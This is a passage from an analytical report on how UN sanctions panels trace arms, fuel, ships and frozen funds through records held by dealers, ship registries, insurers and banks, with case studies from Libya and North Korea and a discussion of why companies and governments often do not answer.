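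Allied Services could not say what had happened after that, but records from others filled part of the gap. A government letter showed that Tajikistan had removed the plane from its register in December 2015. South Sudan's aviation authority had inspected the plane before departure, and its report showed that a Tajik airline flew it out of Juba on 26 October 2019. A confidential source confirmed that the plane was at Al Jufra, a Libyan air base, on 22 August 2020. The panel had established where the plane had been stored and who flew it away, but it still had no document for the ten months between the departure from Juba and the sighting at Al Jufra, when the plane came into Haftar's service.

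A dealer's records may be false. The panel was investigating several cargo aircraft connected with a company called Space Cargo, which replied on 14 November 2020 with sales documents and denied any connection with the illegal acts of others who used the planes. The documents included a bill of sale dated 19 March 2020 for one aircraft. The panel checked with Eagle Enterprise, a company named in connection with that sale, which denied all knowledge of it and insisted that the documents were fake. The panel believed Eagle Enterprise. Public flight trackers had last picked up the plane on the morning of 19 March, heading towards Libya.

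Space Cargo's reply also left out two aircraft. The panel had purchase agreements showing that the company had bought both, and it had identified one of them evacuating Russian military contractors from a Libyan town in April 2020. From the reply alone, the panel would not have known that anything was missing. It caught the omissions and the suspect bill of sale because it could compare the company's account with information from other sources.

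Sellers can be deceived. In June 2019 a group of private military contractors was preparing an operation for Haftar that included kidnapping or killing people in Libya. The group had planned to buy surplus military helicopters from Jordan, but the Jordanian authorities became suspicious and suspended the auction, so the group bought six others within days. A company in the UAE sold it three light helicopters for €1.95 million after the buyers said they were for use in Mozambique. A South African company, Starlite Aviation, sold it three larger ones for about $10.9 million, understanding that they were for a geological survey in Jordan. If both sellers had given the panel their files, the stated destinations would have pointed it to Mozambique and Jordan rather than Libya.

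The panel reconstructed the real route from transport records. Lorries carried the helicopters to Botswana, where the export papers named a Jordanian cargo company that the panel could not find in any aviation database or company list it consulted. Ukrainian-registered cargo planes then took them to Benghazi in four flights between 29 June and 3 July. The waybills, which describe a cargo and its destination, listed a Jordanian address for three of the flights, but the logbooks recorded Benghazi for all four. Jordan and South Africa replied with few of the facts the panel had asked for. The UAE, where the operation's three main companies were based, had not answered any request by the time the panel reported.

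### Fuel has no serial number

Commodities are harder to trace than weapons, because a tonne of diesel has no serial number and can be mixed with diesel from elsewhere. In December 2017 the Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. In 2018 the North Korea panel wrote to oil companies and commodity traders to ask what safeguards they had. Companies can answer this more easily than a question about a particular cargo, because a compliance department can send its written policy without naming a customer. But the policy will reveal little about where any shipment went. At most, the panel can hold the company to that policy if one of its cargoes later turns up in the wrong place.

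The Libya panel has relied on quantities instead, treating jet fuel as a military supply when eastern Libya receives far more than its civil aviation has historically needed. On 10 September 2020 a German frigate in a European Union naval operation stopped the tanker Royal Diamond 7. Its crew confirmed that the cargo was jet fuel for Benghazi, and the Greek port authorities seized it two weeks later. The intended recipients were under Haftar's direct control, and the panel found it almost certain that the fuel was for military use. The case did not depend on a trader's contract, which might have named the buyer and the price, because a warship had inspected the cargo, but few cargoes are inspected in this way.

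A lawful seller's records can also help by showing what it did not sell. For its 2023 report, the panel identified 24 tankers that had loaded refined petroleum in Benghazi. Libya's National Oil Corporation and its fuel distributor, the Brega Petroleum Marketing Company, told the panel that these exports were illegal. Both had an interest in saying so if fuel was being diverted from their own supply chain, but their statement is still useful because it leaves the tanker owners and their customers to produce any contract they have.

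### Working without a reply

On 19 November 2019 the Libya panel found pictures on social media of three internal Tripoli government letters about transfers of €70.4 million, €169.9 million and €169 million to SSTEK, a Turkish armaments group. The panel sent a letter about the transfers on 19 December and received no response.

The panel concluded that the payments were "almost certain" to be for military supplies that broke the embargo. That is a reasonable reading of large transfers to an arms company, but the panel could not say what the money had bought, how much of it had arrived, or when, which are details a sales ledger would contain. The letters show that officials requested and discussed transfers, which is weaker evidence than a bank receipt. The total is also uncertain, because the last two sums are so close that they may refer to a single payment, in which case SSTEK was due about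 €240 million instead of €409 million.

When a panel has no sales record, it can sometimes identify a weapon's supplier by elimination. In 2019, after air strikes in Libya, the panel examined the remains of a Chinese-made missile. According to Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*, only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE used the missile, which they fired from the Wing Loong, a Chinese drone. The panel thought it almost certain that neither China nor the manufacturer had supplied Libya directly, and it asked China for information that might identify who had. Of the countries left, only the UAE was known to be backing Haftar. In its 2021 report, the panel held the UAE responsible for moving at least nine Wing Loong drones from a Libyan base to Egypt. This method works for a rare weapon, but it would not have worked for the Mugin drone, which anyone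 could buy.

Documents from other sources can make a company's silence almost irrelevant. The airline FlySky never answered the panel about a flight from Abu Dhabi to Sidi Barani, a military air base in western Egypt, on the night of 24 September 2020, but the panel had the flight's papers. The cargo manifest described the load as food and medicine, without details or a signature. The waybill came from a different airline, and the customs declaration gave Alexandria as the destination. The flight plan, the pilot's log and the weight calculations were accurate. A false weight calculation can crash the plane, and the panel attributed the accuracy of these papers to the crew's responsibility for them.

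The panel counted 18 suspicious signs and found a violation "beyond any reasonable doubt". That finding goes somewhat further than the papers support, because nobody had seen the cargo. The papers showed that somebody was hiding something on a route already known for supplying Haftar. An inventory from whoever packed the plane would have shown what the cargo was.

The Sudan panel was more cautious in a similar position. UN experts tracked 24 heavy cargo planes landing at Amdjarass, in eastern Chad, in 2024, and identified three likely land routes for moving weapons on into Sudan, according to The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war*. But the panel could not verify what the planes had carried and left the material out of its main report. The UAE then said the panel had found "no substantiated evidence" against it. The panel had learned more from the serial number on the mortar rounds,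 because it tied particular goods to a particular buyer.

People who saw the goods can supply some of the information missing from the flight records. Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz (2026) reported for Reuters that a draft of the Sudan panel's 2026 report cites four sources for its finding that certain Boeing 727s carried RSF fighters, mercenaries, drones and weapons. Four reliable witnesses to a delivery are better evidence than a flight track, but they would not usually know who made the drones or paid for them.

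All these methods need an arms expert on the panel. In June 2025 Yemen's government seized 750 tons of weapons and other illicit material, probably the best opportunity in years to trace the Houthis' suppliers through markings and parts. According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025), the panel inspected seized goods that July, but it had no arms expert and could not include a detailed analysis of weapons. Of the 87 letters the panel sent that year, only 10 went to companies and other organisations. The arms expert started on 3 October, a month after the panel submitted its report.

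## Ship registries, shipowners and insurers

Larger merchant ships each have a seven-digit number that stays with the hull through every change of name, owner and flag. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, oversees the numbering. The number helps a panel trace a ship, much as a serial number helps it trace a mortar round. It also gives the panel more organisations to write to, because at least five kinds keep records on each ship.

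### Who keeps which record

The ship registry has the owner's application, the bill of sale and, once the ship has left the registry, a deletion certificate stating the reason. The registered owner is often a shell company with no other assets. A separate manager usually runs the ship and has the crew lists, voyage orders and fuel receipts. International safety rules require one company to hold a "document of compliance" for the ship's safe operation. Shipping databases also list that company, which gives investigators another name when the owner is a shell.

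A classification society surveys a ship's hull and machinery and certifies that they meet technical standards, so it should know which engine is in which ship. A liability insurer, often a mutual club of shipowners, knows who asked for cover and who pays for it. In countries that have joined the 2001 convention on pollution from ships' fuel, registered ships above 1,000 gross tons must insure against spills of their own fuel. The flag state certifies the policy, so its registry should also know the insurer's name.

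Tracking companies collect signals from the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's name, number and position. A panel can buy these records without help from anyone connected with the ship. But the crew enter the ship's identity and can lie about it. The annexes to the North Korea panel's midterm report (UN Security Council, 2021) describe a North Korean ship, the Chang Phyong, that posed as a Sri Lankan vessel in March 2021. In May it broadcast that it was a wing-in-ground-effect craft, which skims just above the water.

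### Registries run by companies

Some flag states leave much of their registry work to private firms. International Registries, Inc. (2025), an American company, supports both the ship registry and the company registry of the Marshall Islands, whose fleet passed 206 million gross tons in November 2025. Anyone registering a ship there must own it through a Marshall Islands business entity, so the firm helps administer the records of both the ship and the company that owns it. Liberia, which has the world's largest registry, also uses a company, the Liberian International Ship & Corporate Registry.

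When a panel writes to such a flag state, its letter goes to the government, but a contractor holds the files. As the contractor's client, the government can presumably tell it to search them. If the government does nothing, the panel can write to the contractor directly, but the contractor may be based in another country that has no obligations over the ship. Registries also charge fees, and an operator that earns a share of them loses income when it strikes off a ship.

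US law obliges companies that act for foreign governments to file their publicity with the Justice Department. In March 2026, International Registries, Inc. (2026) filed pages from its blog, including news of a seminar for nautical inspectors in Piraeus. The company has no such obligation to tell a UN sanctions panel who owns or controls a ship.

### The Billions No. 18

In October 2017 the tanker Billions No. 18 transferred refined petroleum at sea to a North Korean tanker, and on 28 December the UN added Billions No. 18 to its sanctions list. In January 2018 the ship briefly broadcast a new name, Kingsway, before its signal disappeared.

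A tanker called Uni Wealth joined the Mongolian register in the middle of that year. According to its papers, it was an existing Chinese ship, the Zhe Sheng 26, which had passed to Better Smart Ltd, a Belize company. In November the Uni Wealth became the Apex, and a year later it began broadcasting the name Shun Fa. On 5 May 2021 it entered a port in a country that the panel did not name. The authorities impounded it after confirming that its identity was disguised. They found that its engine details matched those of the Billions No. 18 and that somebody had tampered with the IMO number on the ship.

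The UN Panel of Experts uses the term "identity laundering" for altering a listed ship's appearance, fraudulently obtaining a different IMO number, and sailing the ship as another vessel. The Billions No. 18 sailed under a false identity for nearly three years while under sanctions. The panel's published file records five requests about the ship, with the following results by August 2021.

| Recipient | Connection with the ship | Result |
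|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Flag state from 2018 | Sent registration and cancellation forms, details of ownership changes and a letter from the latest owner |
| Belize | Country where Better Smart was incorporated | No reply |
| Taizhou Zhesheng Shipping, China | Listed owner of the Zhe Sheng 26 | No reply |
| Yong An Shipping, Malaysia | Submitted registration papers for Better Smart | No reply |
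| Chen Chao-Jung | Sole director of Better Smart | No reply |

The three private recipients were the most likely to know how the false identity arose. The panel had asked Taizhou Zhesheng for the sale documents, and Yong An for papers on the ship, information on the services it had provided to Chen, and his contact details. Their silence was not unusual, because companies and individuals answered the panel even less often than governments did.

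The panel still established, from photographs on shipping websites, that the Zhe Sheng 26 and the ship that claimed to be it had very different structures. It also found that Chen's address was in the same building in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, as the office of the company that had held the Kingsway's document of compliance. The shared address linked the old identity to the new one, but it does not prove that Chen controlled either ship.

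The most conclusive evidence came from the port authorities, who could board the ship. The panel could not say who had paid for the alterations to the Shun Fa or whom it had supplied under its new identity. The panel inferred that the ship had probably transferred cargo to other vessels, because there were gaps in its signal and it had loitered at sea for days. A manager's voyage orders might have identified those vessels.

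Mongolia's papers named an earlier owner, New East Investment, and a later one, Joy Wealthy Trading of Hong Kong, which had bought the ship in October 2019. Shipping databases had not recorded the changes. Joy Wealthy's owner, a Mr Wang, had written to the Mongolian authorities, saying he had checked the ship before buying it and found no problem with the registry. He added that if the ship was under sanctions, he was "also a victim". He may have been telling the truth, in which case a fraudulent registration had reassured him.

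The published file records no letter from the panel to Mr Wang, to New East Investment, or to any insurer or classification society. The panel may have learned the two owners' names too late to write to them before its deadline. Writing to an insurer would still have been worthwhile, because whoever bought cover for the Apex had to give the insurer a name and a means of payment.

### Honest registries and hidden owners

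Mongolia had genuinely registered the Apex, but under a false identity, so it could answer honestly from its files and still repeat the false details. A registry can more easily expose a ship that only broadcasts a flag it has no right to fly. In March 2021 the North Korean ship Un Bong 2 was posing as the Tanzanian Jin Long. Tanzania told the panel that it had removed the Jin Long from its registry in October 2016 and had never registered any ship under two other numbers that the Un Bong 2 was using.

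Shell companies create a different problem, because every document can be accurate. A Member State reported that the Ji Yuan, then under Sierra Leone's flag, had carried an S-Class Mercedes to North Korea in the autumn of 2019. Sierra Leone and Mongolia sent the panel their papers on the ship. A South Korean shipping company had sold it on 26 July 2019 for $1.1 million to Good Job Trading of Hong Kong. Twenty days later Good Job transferred the ship's shares for $1 to Jiyuan Shipping Ltd, a company registered in Britain.

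The price suggests that the same people controlled both companies, but the bill of sale could not show who they were. Jiyuan's director had an address in Fujian, China. Its corporate secretary, a firm that handles other companies' paperwork, had also worked for two owners whose ships the panel had already reported for sanctions violations. Britain replied that it was following up the panel's questions. By then Jiyuan Shipping had dissolved, in March 2021, so a binding duty on the company would have come too late.

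The listed owner of another tanker, the Xin Hai, was a company in the British Virgin Islands that gave a Hong Kong firm as its postal address. The Hong Kong firm dissolved in March 2018, but the entry stayed unchanged until the ship joined North Korea's fleet two years later.

A professional firm that serves many ships can be a better source than any one owner. The panel suspected that the Gold Star had repeatedly supplied North Korean tankers in late 2019 and 2020. It sought information from at least seven governments, the ship's operator, J&C Shipping, and a manager there, Cheng Bin. It also wrote to Union Bureau of Shipping, a classification society in China that had provided services or certificates to the Gold Star. A shipping database linked Union Bureau to five other tankers that had delivered petroleum to North Korea. J&C, Cheng and Union Bureau did not reply. A reply from Union Bureau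 might have shown who ordered and paid for its work on all six ships.

Shipowners do sometimes answer. South Korea's Young Sung Global sent the panel the contract for its July 2019 sale of the tanker Woo Jeong and explained how brokers had found the buyer, Deepika Shipping and Trading. The Woo Jeong later joined North Korea's fleet. The panel already knew Deepika as the listed owner of another tanker that had delivered fuel to North Korea and also later joined its fleet. As a legitimate seller, Young Sung apparently had no reason to withhold its sales records. But the records traced the Woo Jeong only as far as Deepika, and the panel was still investigating when it reported.

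A binding duty to answer would have added little to Mongolia's reply on the Apex, because Mongolia had already sent its papers. The registry needed to know more before it accepted the ship. In 2021 the panel made two non-binding recommendations. Registries should require recent photographs of every ship that applies, and countries that register foreign-owned ships should identify each person who owns or controls the company behind a ship. Photographs would probably have exposed the Apex. It would have been harder to verify who owned or controlled the company, as it would be for a cloud provider whose customer is a shell company.

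### A tanker off Benghazi

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that only 48 vessels carried all the illicit diesel exports it identified from Benghazi, and some called there up to 15 times. The ships' average carrying capacity rose from 5,700 to 9,970 deadweight tons. Crews transferred many cargoes from ship to ship in international waters, mostly off Malta, and often had their transponders off. Lawful traders rarely do this, so the panel concluded that the operators of both the supplying and the receiving ships knew the fuel was illicit.

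One of the most active ships was the MT Mardi. From that ship, the panel identified a network of twelve others and named Aleksandros Cenevezoz, a Greek-Turkish dual national, as a leading organiser. It attributed an estimated 450,000 tons of illegal exports to the network and linked its leaders to senior members of Libyan armed groups. The panel got further than it did with the Billions No. 18, where it had ownership papers but could not get beyond the company directors they named. A fleet that keeps returning to one harbour gives investigators more to compare than a single ship that changes its name, and sources inside Libya could tell them about the people on shore. The report's main text gives the destination of the diesel only as foreign markets. The ships' charter contracts or delivery receipts should have identified the buyers.

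Libya also had an official focal point, whose job included telling the UN about illicit petroleum shipments. The focal point informed the panel that on 18 April 2024 the tanker Minerva Rita had tried to deliver diesel to Benghazi without an order from Libya's National Oil Corporation. The ship left without entering Libyan waters, and in August it delivered gasoline there with the corporation's authorisation. Distinguishing the attempted delivery from the lawful one required a list of orders as well as tracking data.

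By then the oil ministry had replaced the corporation as focal point, but it could not track imports and exports day by day. The panel found that cooperation had declined, partly for this reason, and that the focal point was failing to report rampant smuggling. A reporting duty works best when it falls on whoever keeps the daily records.

### What registries have done voluntarily

Registries have struck off ships that the panel or governments accused of violating sanctions. A ship that is struck off loses its legal right to a flag but can keep sailing. Sierra Leone struck off the tanker Diamond 8 in August 2020 for its part in sanctions violations. In May 2021 the ship was off the Chinese coast, broadcasting an identity that Mongolia had cancelled in September 2020 because of links with North Korea. Another tanker, the Xing Ming Yang 888, had been without a flag since November 2018 and was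 still sailing in May 2021.

A ship deleted from one registry can also join another. Sierra Leone removed the Ji Yuan on 3 April 2020 and recorded prohibited activities involving North Korea as a reason. Four months later the ship was sailing under Mongolia's flag with a new name, and it kept that flag until June 2021.

Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama had set up the Registry Information Sharing Compact (RISC) in August 2019 to prevent this. Its members tell each other which ships they have struck off, so that an owner cannot move a struck-off ship to another member's registry unnoticed, as Lloyd's List explained. Membership is voluntary, and neither Sierra Leone nor Mongolia is on a list of members given by Maritime Cook Islands, the company that runs the Cook Islands registry. The Ji Yuan's move is therefore stronger evidence that the compact had too few members than that its method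 failed.

The registries' motives were probably mixed, but American pressure looks important, because a registry has little to offer shipowners if its ships lose access to American ports, banks or customers. In March 2019 the US Treasury put the Kingsway on a list of tankers that it believed had transferred fuel to North Korean ships, and the compact followed five months later. IBJ's *Liberian Registry CEO announces new tool to strengthen maritime compliance* (2024) dates the launch of an online database for members to August 2024. The launch was a US State Department event, according to Blenkey, in *Ship registries launch RISC*, although the organisers described the project as a sovereign decision by the participating states.

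The compact can penalise a member by cutting off its access. In May 2025 Maritime Cook Islands learned that it had lost access over a "potential violation of the Terms and Conditions". It told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that it wrote to the founding members on 8, 13 and 21 May to ask what it had done and received no answer. The company insisted that it kept no sanctioned ships on its register and had taken none that another member had flagged. The dispute shows that the founders will act against a member, but outsiders cannot judge whether they were right, because the founders published no evidence and the company had no evident means of appeal.

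Panama has gone further by changing its law. A decree of October 2024 lets its maritime authority remove a ship from the registry without the owner's consent if the owner is on an international sanctions list. *The Government of Panama rejects misleading claims*, published in Ship Management International, reports that Panama had cancelled 214 registrations, covering more than 12 million gross tons. The government issued the figures while defending itself against criticism of its part in enforcing sanctions on Iran, and that criticism may be one reason it has acted so forcefully. The decree works only when the owner's name is on a list, and the owners of the Ji Yuan could create a new company, not yet on any list, for $1 and some paperwork.

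To protect themselves, insurers rely mainly on the sanctions clause, a policy term that lets them refuse a claim if paying it would expose them to penalties under sanctions law. The clause's effect on smugglers is hard to establish. A Member State told the North Korea panel that sanctions had raised insurance premiums and other costs even for North Korea's lawful trade. This suggests that some insurers had become wary, but smugglers may still find cover. Foreign fleets that had bought fishing rights in North Korean waters were insured by the Korea National Insurance Corporation, which is on the UN sanctions list. A duty on insurers to report each refusal or cancellation would give a panel warnings that now stay in the insurers' files.

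These measures had not stopped evasion by 2025. Flag-hopping, the practice of changing registries to avoid scrutiny, peaked that year, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI described ships serving Russia and Iran that hid their owners, turned off their transponders or flew flags they had no right to use. Deletion may still be useful, and may have caused some of the hopping, because every ship that Panama removes has to find another flag or sail without one.

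The engine check that confirmed the identity of the Billions No. 18 required the ship to enter a port. The Paris MoU (2026), through which maritime authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic coordinate ship inspections, warned that ships outside legitimate oversight were passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, so its normal inspections do not reach them. The inspection bodies of different regions shared more information in 2025, but they have little to share about a ship that none of them has boarded, beyond its movements and whatever identity it broadcasts.

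## Banks and payment firms

A payment can show who controls a shell company when the company's own papers do not. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya believed that some directors and shareholders of the companies around Aleksandros Cenevezoz, the diesel smuggler, were front men or invented names. It linked him to four of these companies because he had paid their registration or maintenance fees. Those four companies' ships carried about 412,000 of the 451,000 tonnes of diesel that the panel attributed to the network. The bank that handled the fees should have a record of these payments and of whatever else he paid for from that account.

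### What a bank knows and whom it may tell

A bank knows which person or company holds each account. In most countries, laws against money laundering also require it to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The bank often has to rely on what the customer tells it, so this information can be false. For each transfer, the payment message names the payer, the payee and their banks. If the two banks have no accounts with each other, one or more correspondent banks pass the money along, and each keeps its own record. An international payment can therefore leave records at three or four banks in as many countries.

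Several kinds of law discourage banks and payment firms from telling a panel what they know. The oldest is bank secrecy. Banks owe their customers confidentiality, and in some countries, including Switzerland, an employee who breaches it can go to prison. The duty normally doesn't apply if the customer consents or if a court or supervisor orders disclosure, but a letter from a UN panel is neither consent nor an order.

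Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it matters more for a director or beneficial owner than for the company itself. In the European Union, a bank needs a legal ground for sharing this data, and must meet further conditions if the recipient is an international organisation. A legal obligation is one ground, but it has to come from EU or national law, so a Security Council resolution that urges cooperation does not create one. The bank could argue that it has a legitimate interest in helping the panel, but it would have to defend that argument if the customer complained.

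The law on suspicious transactions is stricter still. A bank that suspects its customer's money comes from crime must report this to its country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses such reports. It may not tell the customer that it has done so, and in many countries it may not tell anyone else, because a warning would let the customer move the money. The bank may still be free to discuss the transactions themselves, but a cautious lawyer will worry that the ones it chose to discuss would reveal what it had reported. Financial intelligence units exchange information with each other, usually on condition that the recipient asks before passing it on, but sanctions panels are not part of this exchange.

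A bank must report to its own country's financial intelligence unit without being asked, and it faces a penalty if it fails to. The law generally protects it from customer lawsuits over reports made in good faith. A UN panel, by contrast, has to find the bank and ask it for information, and the bank may have no protection if it answers.

### The frozen Libyan billions

In March 2011 the Security Council froze the assets of the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and of the Libyan Africa Investment Portfolio, a smaller state fund. The freeze was meant to preserve the money for the Libyan people. Banks may still charge for the "routine holding or maintenance" of the funds, but the bank's home state must notify the sanctions committee first.

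The Libya panel's 2024 report found that ten Member States and sixteen financial institutions or entities had repeatedly failed to comply. (An annex says nine and fifteen, but the table in the main text supports the higher figures if branches of one bank in different countries count separately.) Two of the sixteen, the Africa portfolio itself and its London manager, FM Capital Partners, were not banks. The breaches mostly concerned fees, interest and reinvestment, so the panel did not have to find hidden accounts, and it already knew who owned the money and could get information from the owner, who was willing to talk.

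The Investment Authority, which owned the frozen money, was the panel's best source. It had a strong reason to help, because it had sent the committee a plan for reinvesting part of the money and the panel had to assess that plan. It met the panel four times, once online, held a workshop, and sent seven formal submissions and seventeen emails.

Bank ABC of Bahrain is the only bank in the panel's table of letters to companies, where it appears under two forms of its name. The bank answered all five letters. The panel dealt with the others through their governments or in meetings. It visited Euroclear in Brussels in June 2024 and spoke to it online in October. Euroclear is a Belgian institution that holds securities and settles trades for other financial firms. The panel also held video calls with HSBC in Luxembourg, and with HSBC, Credit Suisse and British Arab Commercial Bank in the United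 Kingdom.

Among the home states, Belgium, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Bahrain answered all twelve letters, on all subjects, that the panel sent them between November 2023 and October 2024, while Germany, France, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Tunisia answered one of eleven. The panel still had information about holdings at some banks in the countries that did not answer. It listed six banks outside Libya where the Investment Authority had placed frozen money in time deposits, which pay interest for a fixed period.

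| Bank | Country | Deposits, February 2024 | Government's response on the deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Arab Commercial Bank | United Kingdom | $259.7 million | Explained the licences it had issued |
| Banque BIA | France | $110.6 million | Gave no relevant information |
| Arab Petroleum Investments Corporation | Saudi Arabia | $92.0 million | None |
| Bank ABC | United Kingdom | $90.9 million | Explained the licences it had issued |
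| First Abu Dhabi Bank | UAE | $57.9 million | None |
| North Africa International Bank | Tunisia | $7.7 million | None |

The figures probably came from the Investment Authority, which had placed the deposits itself. The panel could therefore account for about $268 million in the banks of France, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Tunisia, even though those governments did not reply. But it did not learn why they had allowed the deposits, and their reasons might have been as good as Britain's.

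### How the banks defended themselves

The dispute with Euroclear was about who had paid negative interest, a charge for holding cash. The Investment Authority keeps money with Bank ABC and with HSBC in Luxembourg, which keep some of it at Euroclear. From 2017, Euroclear charged negative interest on balances that included the frozen Libyan money. The charges came to about $33 million on the authority's cash and about $35 million on the cash of the Libyan Foreign Investment Company, which the UN sanctions list treats as another name for the authority.

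Euroclear replied that it had taken nothing from the frozen accounts. It said it had charged its own customers, Bank ABC and HSBC, and debited their unfrozen accounts. It added that it had no relationship with its customers' clients, although it might know who they were, depending on how the customer had set up its accounts.

The panel examined how the charges arose and rejected this. Euroclear's terms treat all of a customer's cash accounts as a single current account, and the amounts charged matched the frozen Libyan balances. Bank ABC then asked the authority for reimbursement. Until October 2017, Euroclear took such charges directly from accounts set up for the authority's income, so the panel called the later method a bookkeeping arrangement. The panel's reasoning about the cause of the charge is convincing. It was more cautious about the damage, because the authority had not yet paid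 Bank ABC and no frozen money had left that part of the fund.

HSBC in Luxembourg had already debited $12.3 million from the authority's frozen dollar account to recover negative interest. HSBC said that a British Treasury licence allowed this and that it had kept Luxembourg's finance ministry informed. The panel held that Luxembourg should have notified the UN committee each time, and found that it had not. According to an earlier passage in the same annex, Luxembourg did notify the committee about paying negative interest from the account. The annex does not reconcile the two statements. Luxembourg told the panel that central bank policy had caused the negative rates. The panel compared the charges with the published rates and found that HSBC had charged negative interest on dollars, although the US Federal Reserve never set a negative rate.

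Bank ABC defended its custody fees by citing a September 2019 notification, in which Bahrain told the committee of $7.7 million in fees covering three quarters. The committee did not object. Bank ABC understood this as a general approval and went on deducting fees every quarter, $50.9 million in all by the end of 2023. The panel found that the notification covered only the three quarters. The bank was charging 0.1 per cent of the portfolio's value a year, the rate agreed in 2008 for a wider service that included buying and selling securities. When the panel asked how much of the fee paid for routine holding, Bank ABC maintained that everything it now did was routine and gave no figure. The bank had answered every letter, but the panel still lacked the figure it needed to calculate the overcharge.

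These replies were useful partly because the banks thought they had acted lawfully. A bank that holds a licence from its own government has good reason to show it to an investigator. The panel learned a great deal about fees and permissions, and the remaining dispute was whether a national licence satisfies a UN rule.

The FM Capital Partners case suggests that more reporting would not by itself have protected the Africa portfolio's money. Britain had notified the committee of the licences it issued to the firm. The committee did not object, and it evidently did not monitor what followed. Over thirteen years under the firm's management, the portfolio gained $3.3 million and paid the firm $178.9 million in fees.

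### Where the answers stopped

The Central Bank of Libya managed $19.7 billion for the Investment Authority and had placed $2.35 billion of it with the Libyan Foreign Bank, which invested the money abroad. When the panel met the Libyan Foreign Bank in Tripoli in June 2024, the bank said it pooled its clients' money and spread it across various institutions. It cited banking secrecy law and gave no further details. It could not confirm how much of the pool belonged to the authority, where that money was, or whether it was frozen.

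The panel found the bank in breach anyway, because nobody had separated or frozen the money. But secrecy prevented it from tracing the $2.35 billion to the institutions that held it. The authority could perhaps have consented to disclosure about its own money, but the money was pooled, so the same records would also concern other clients, who had not consented.

Compulsory powers make it easier for a court to get information from a bank, but the court can still struggle with a witness abroad. In January 2016 the Belgian authorities opened a criminal inquiry into the origin and destination of the frozen funds and the interest on them, covering Euroclear, Bank ABC, HSBC and the authority. In autumn 2021 the authority's chairman, Ali Mahmoud Hassan Mohammed, refused a summons and a police questionnaire, saying that Libyan law prevented him from testifying. A Belgian court issued warrants for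 his arrest that December. He sent an official reply in January 2023, after Belgium had made a formal request to the Libyan authorities, and the court annulled the warrants a year later. The panel, which could not issue warrants, received seven submissions from the authority in a single mandate, but it was asking about a plan that the authority wanted the UN to approve.

Caution can also keep a financial firm from acting when it has permission. The authority was due about €2.6 million from a settlement for investors in Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch financial group. Computershare, the firm handling the claims, refused to pay the money even into a frozen account. In January 2022 Britain's sanctions office confirmed that the payment needed no British licence. Computershare consulted its bank and refused again. The case involved a payment rather than a disclosure, but it suggests that compliance officers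 would want a law requiring banks to talk to a panel, and that a general assurance that banks may do so would not be enough.

### North Korean accounts in other people's names

The Libya panel started with a known owner and looked for the banks, but the North Korea panel often had to start without knowing either. In March 2021 the North Korea panel reported that the country was reaching international banking channels through representatives of its own banks abroad, joint ventures, shell companies, and offshore and virtual assets. That September, it reported that this access continued and that the ownership structures behind sanctions-evading ships were growing more sophisticated.

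Each of these arrangements defeats an asset freeze, because banks apply the freeze by comparing their customers' names with the sanctions list. If a representative of a listed North Korean bank opens an account in the name of a local trading company, the name does not match, so the bank neither freezes the account nor reports it. The bank may have good records of the account without knowing that they concern North Korea. The panel could write to every bank in the city, but it would have to tell them which name to search for, and it does not yet know that name.

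The sale of the Ji Yuan, the ship that carried a Mercedes to North Korea, illustrates what following the money would involve. The panel had the papers on the ship's sale to Good Job Trading of Hong Kong, but a bill of sale need not name any bank. The panel would have to ask the seller which bank the money came from, ask that bank who had opened Good Job's account, and then ask a third institution where the account's funds had come from. It could not write to the bank until the seller had identified it.

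Of the companies in the Libya panel's 2024 report, 53 per cent answered. If three recipients were each as likely to answer and decided independently, the chance of getting all three answers would be about 15 per cent (0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53). This is probably too high for banks, because most of the companies in that report did not have to worry about bank secrecy. An evader can lower the chance further by adding another company and another account.

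A bank is much easier to deal with once somebody has connected a person with a shell company. Mutassim Qadhafi, a son of Libya's former ruler, had money in Malta in the name of Capital Resources Limited. The money was already frozen, and the Libya panel could establish that the Bank of Valletta had deducted high-balance fees from it without any notification to the committee.

A panel can often trace virtual assets from one address to the next before it has to ask any firm for information, because many of them use a public ledger that records every transfer. The ledger does not name the owners. The panel is most likely to find a name at an exchange where the owner turned the assets into ordinary money, provided that the exchange checked its customer's identity. The panel then has only one firm to write to, but that firm has the same reasons as a bank not to answer.

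### Which questions a willing answer can settle

A panel can establish much about a known account through voluntary cooperation, including its balance, the charges on it, and the permission under which a bank acted. In the Libyan case, cooperation worked best where the panel could check the bank's answer against a source the bank did not control, such as a central bank's published rates or the committee's own file.

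It is much weaker on whether an answer is complete. The Investment Authority's plan covered $17.6 billion of frozen funds, while the Libyan Audit Bureau had listed $39 billion. The plan also counted some sums twice and included money that the authority had not yet received. When the panel corrected these errors, the stated cash reserve fell from $9.8 billion to $6.0 billion. The authority may not have intended to mislead anyone, since nobody had audited its accounts since 2008 and some of its banks did not send it regular reports. The panel caught the problem because the plan gave overlapping figures and the panel could compare it with an auditor's report, but a shell company would provide neither.

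A willing bank also cannot tell the panel whether a suspect has accounts elsewhere. Only a government that can question all its banks, or that keeps a central register of accounts, can answer this for its own territory. The panel would need an answer from every country where the suspect might bank.

The Council has since made some permissions conditional on disclosure. In 2025 it allowed certain frozen Libyan cash to be reinvested with the committee's approval, and in July 2026 the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice # 8* set out the information the committee expects in return. An application must list every financial institution in the chain and the accounts that currently hold the money. For each approved arrangement, a Member State must report once a year on the amounts and products, confirm that the capital and income remain frozen, and disclose any movement to another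 country. Such disclosures would have given the panel much of the information it had to piece together about Euroclear, Bank ABC and HSBC.

The duty falls on states. Banks still owe the panel only "full cooperation", and the notice sets no penalty for failing to give it. States "are asked" to respond promptly to the panel's questions about the annual reports. The system can work without a penalty because the committee can refuse the next application. The committee therefore has leverage over an owner who wants to invest money openly, but not over the owner of an account that nobody has frozen.

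## International and European rules that oblige companies to report

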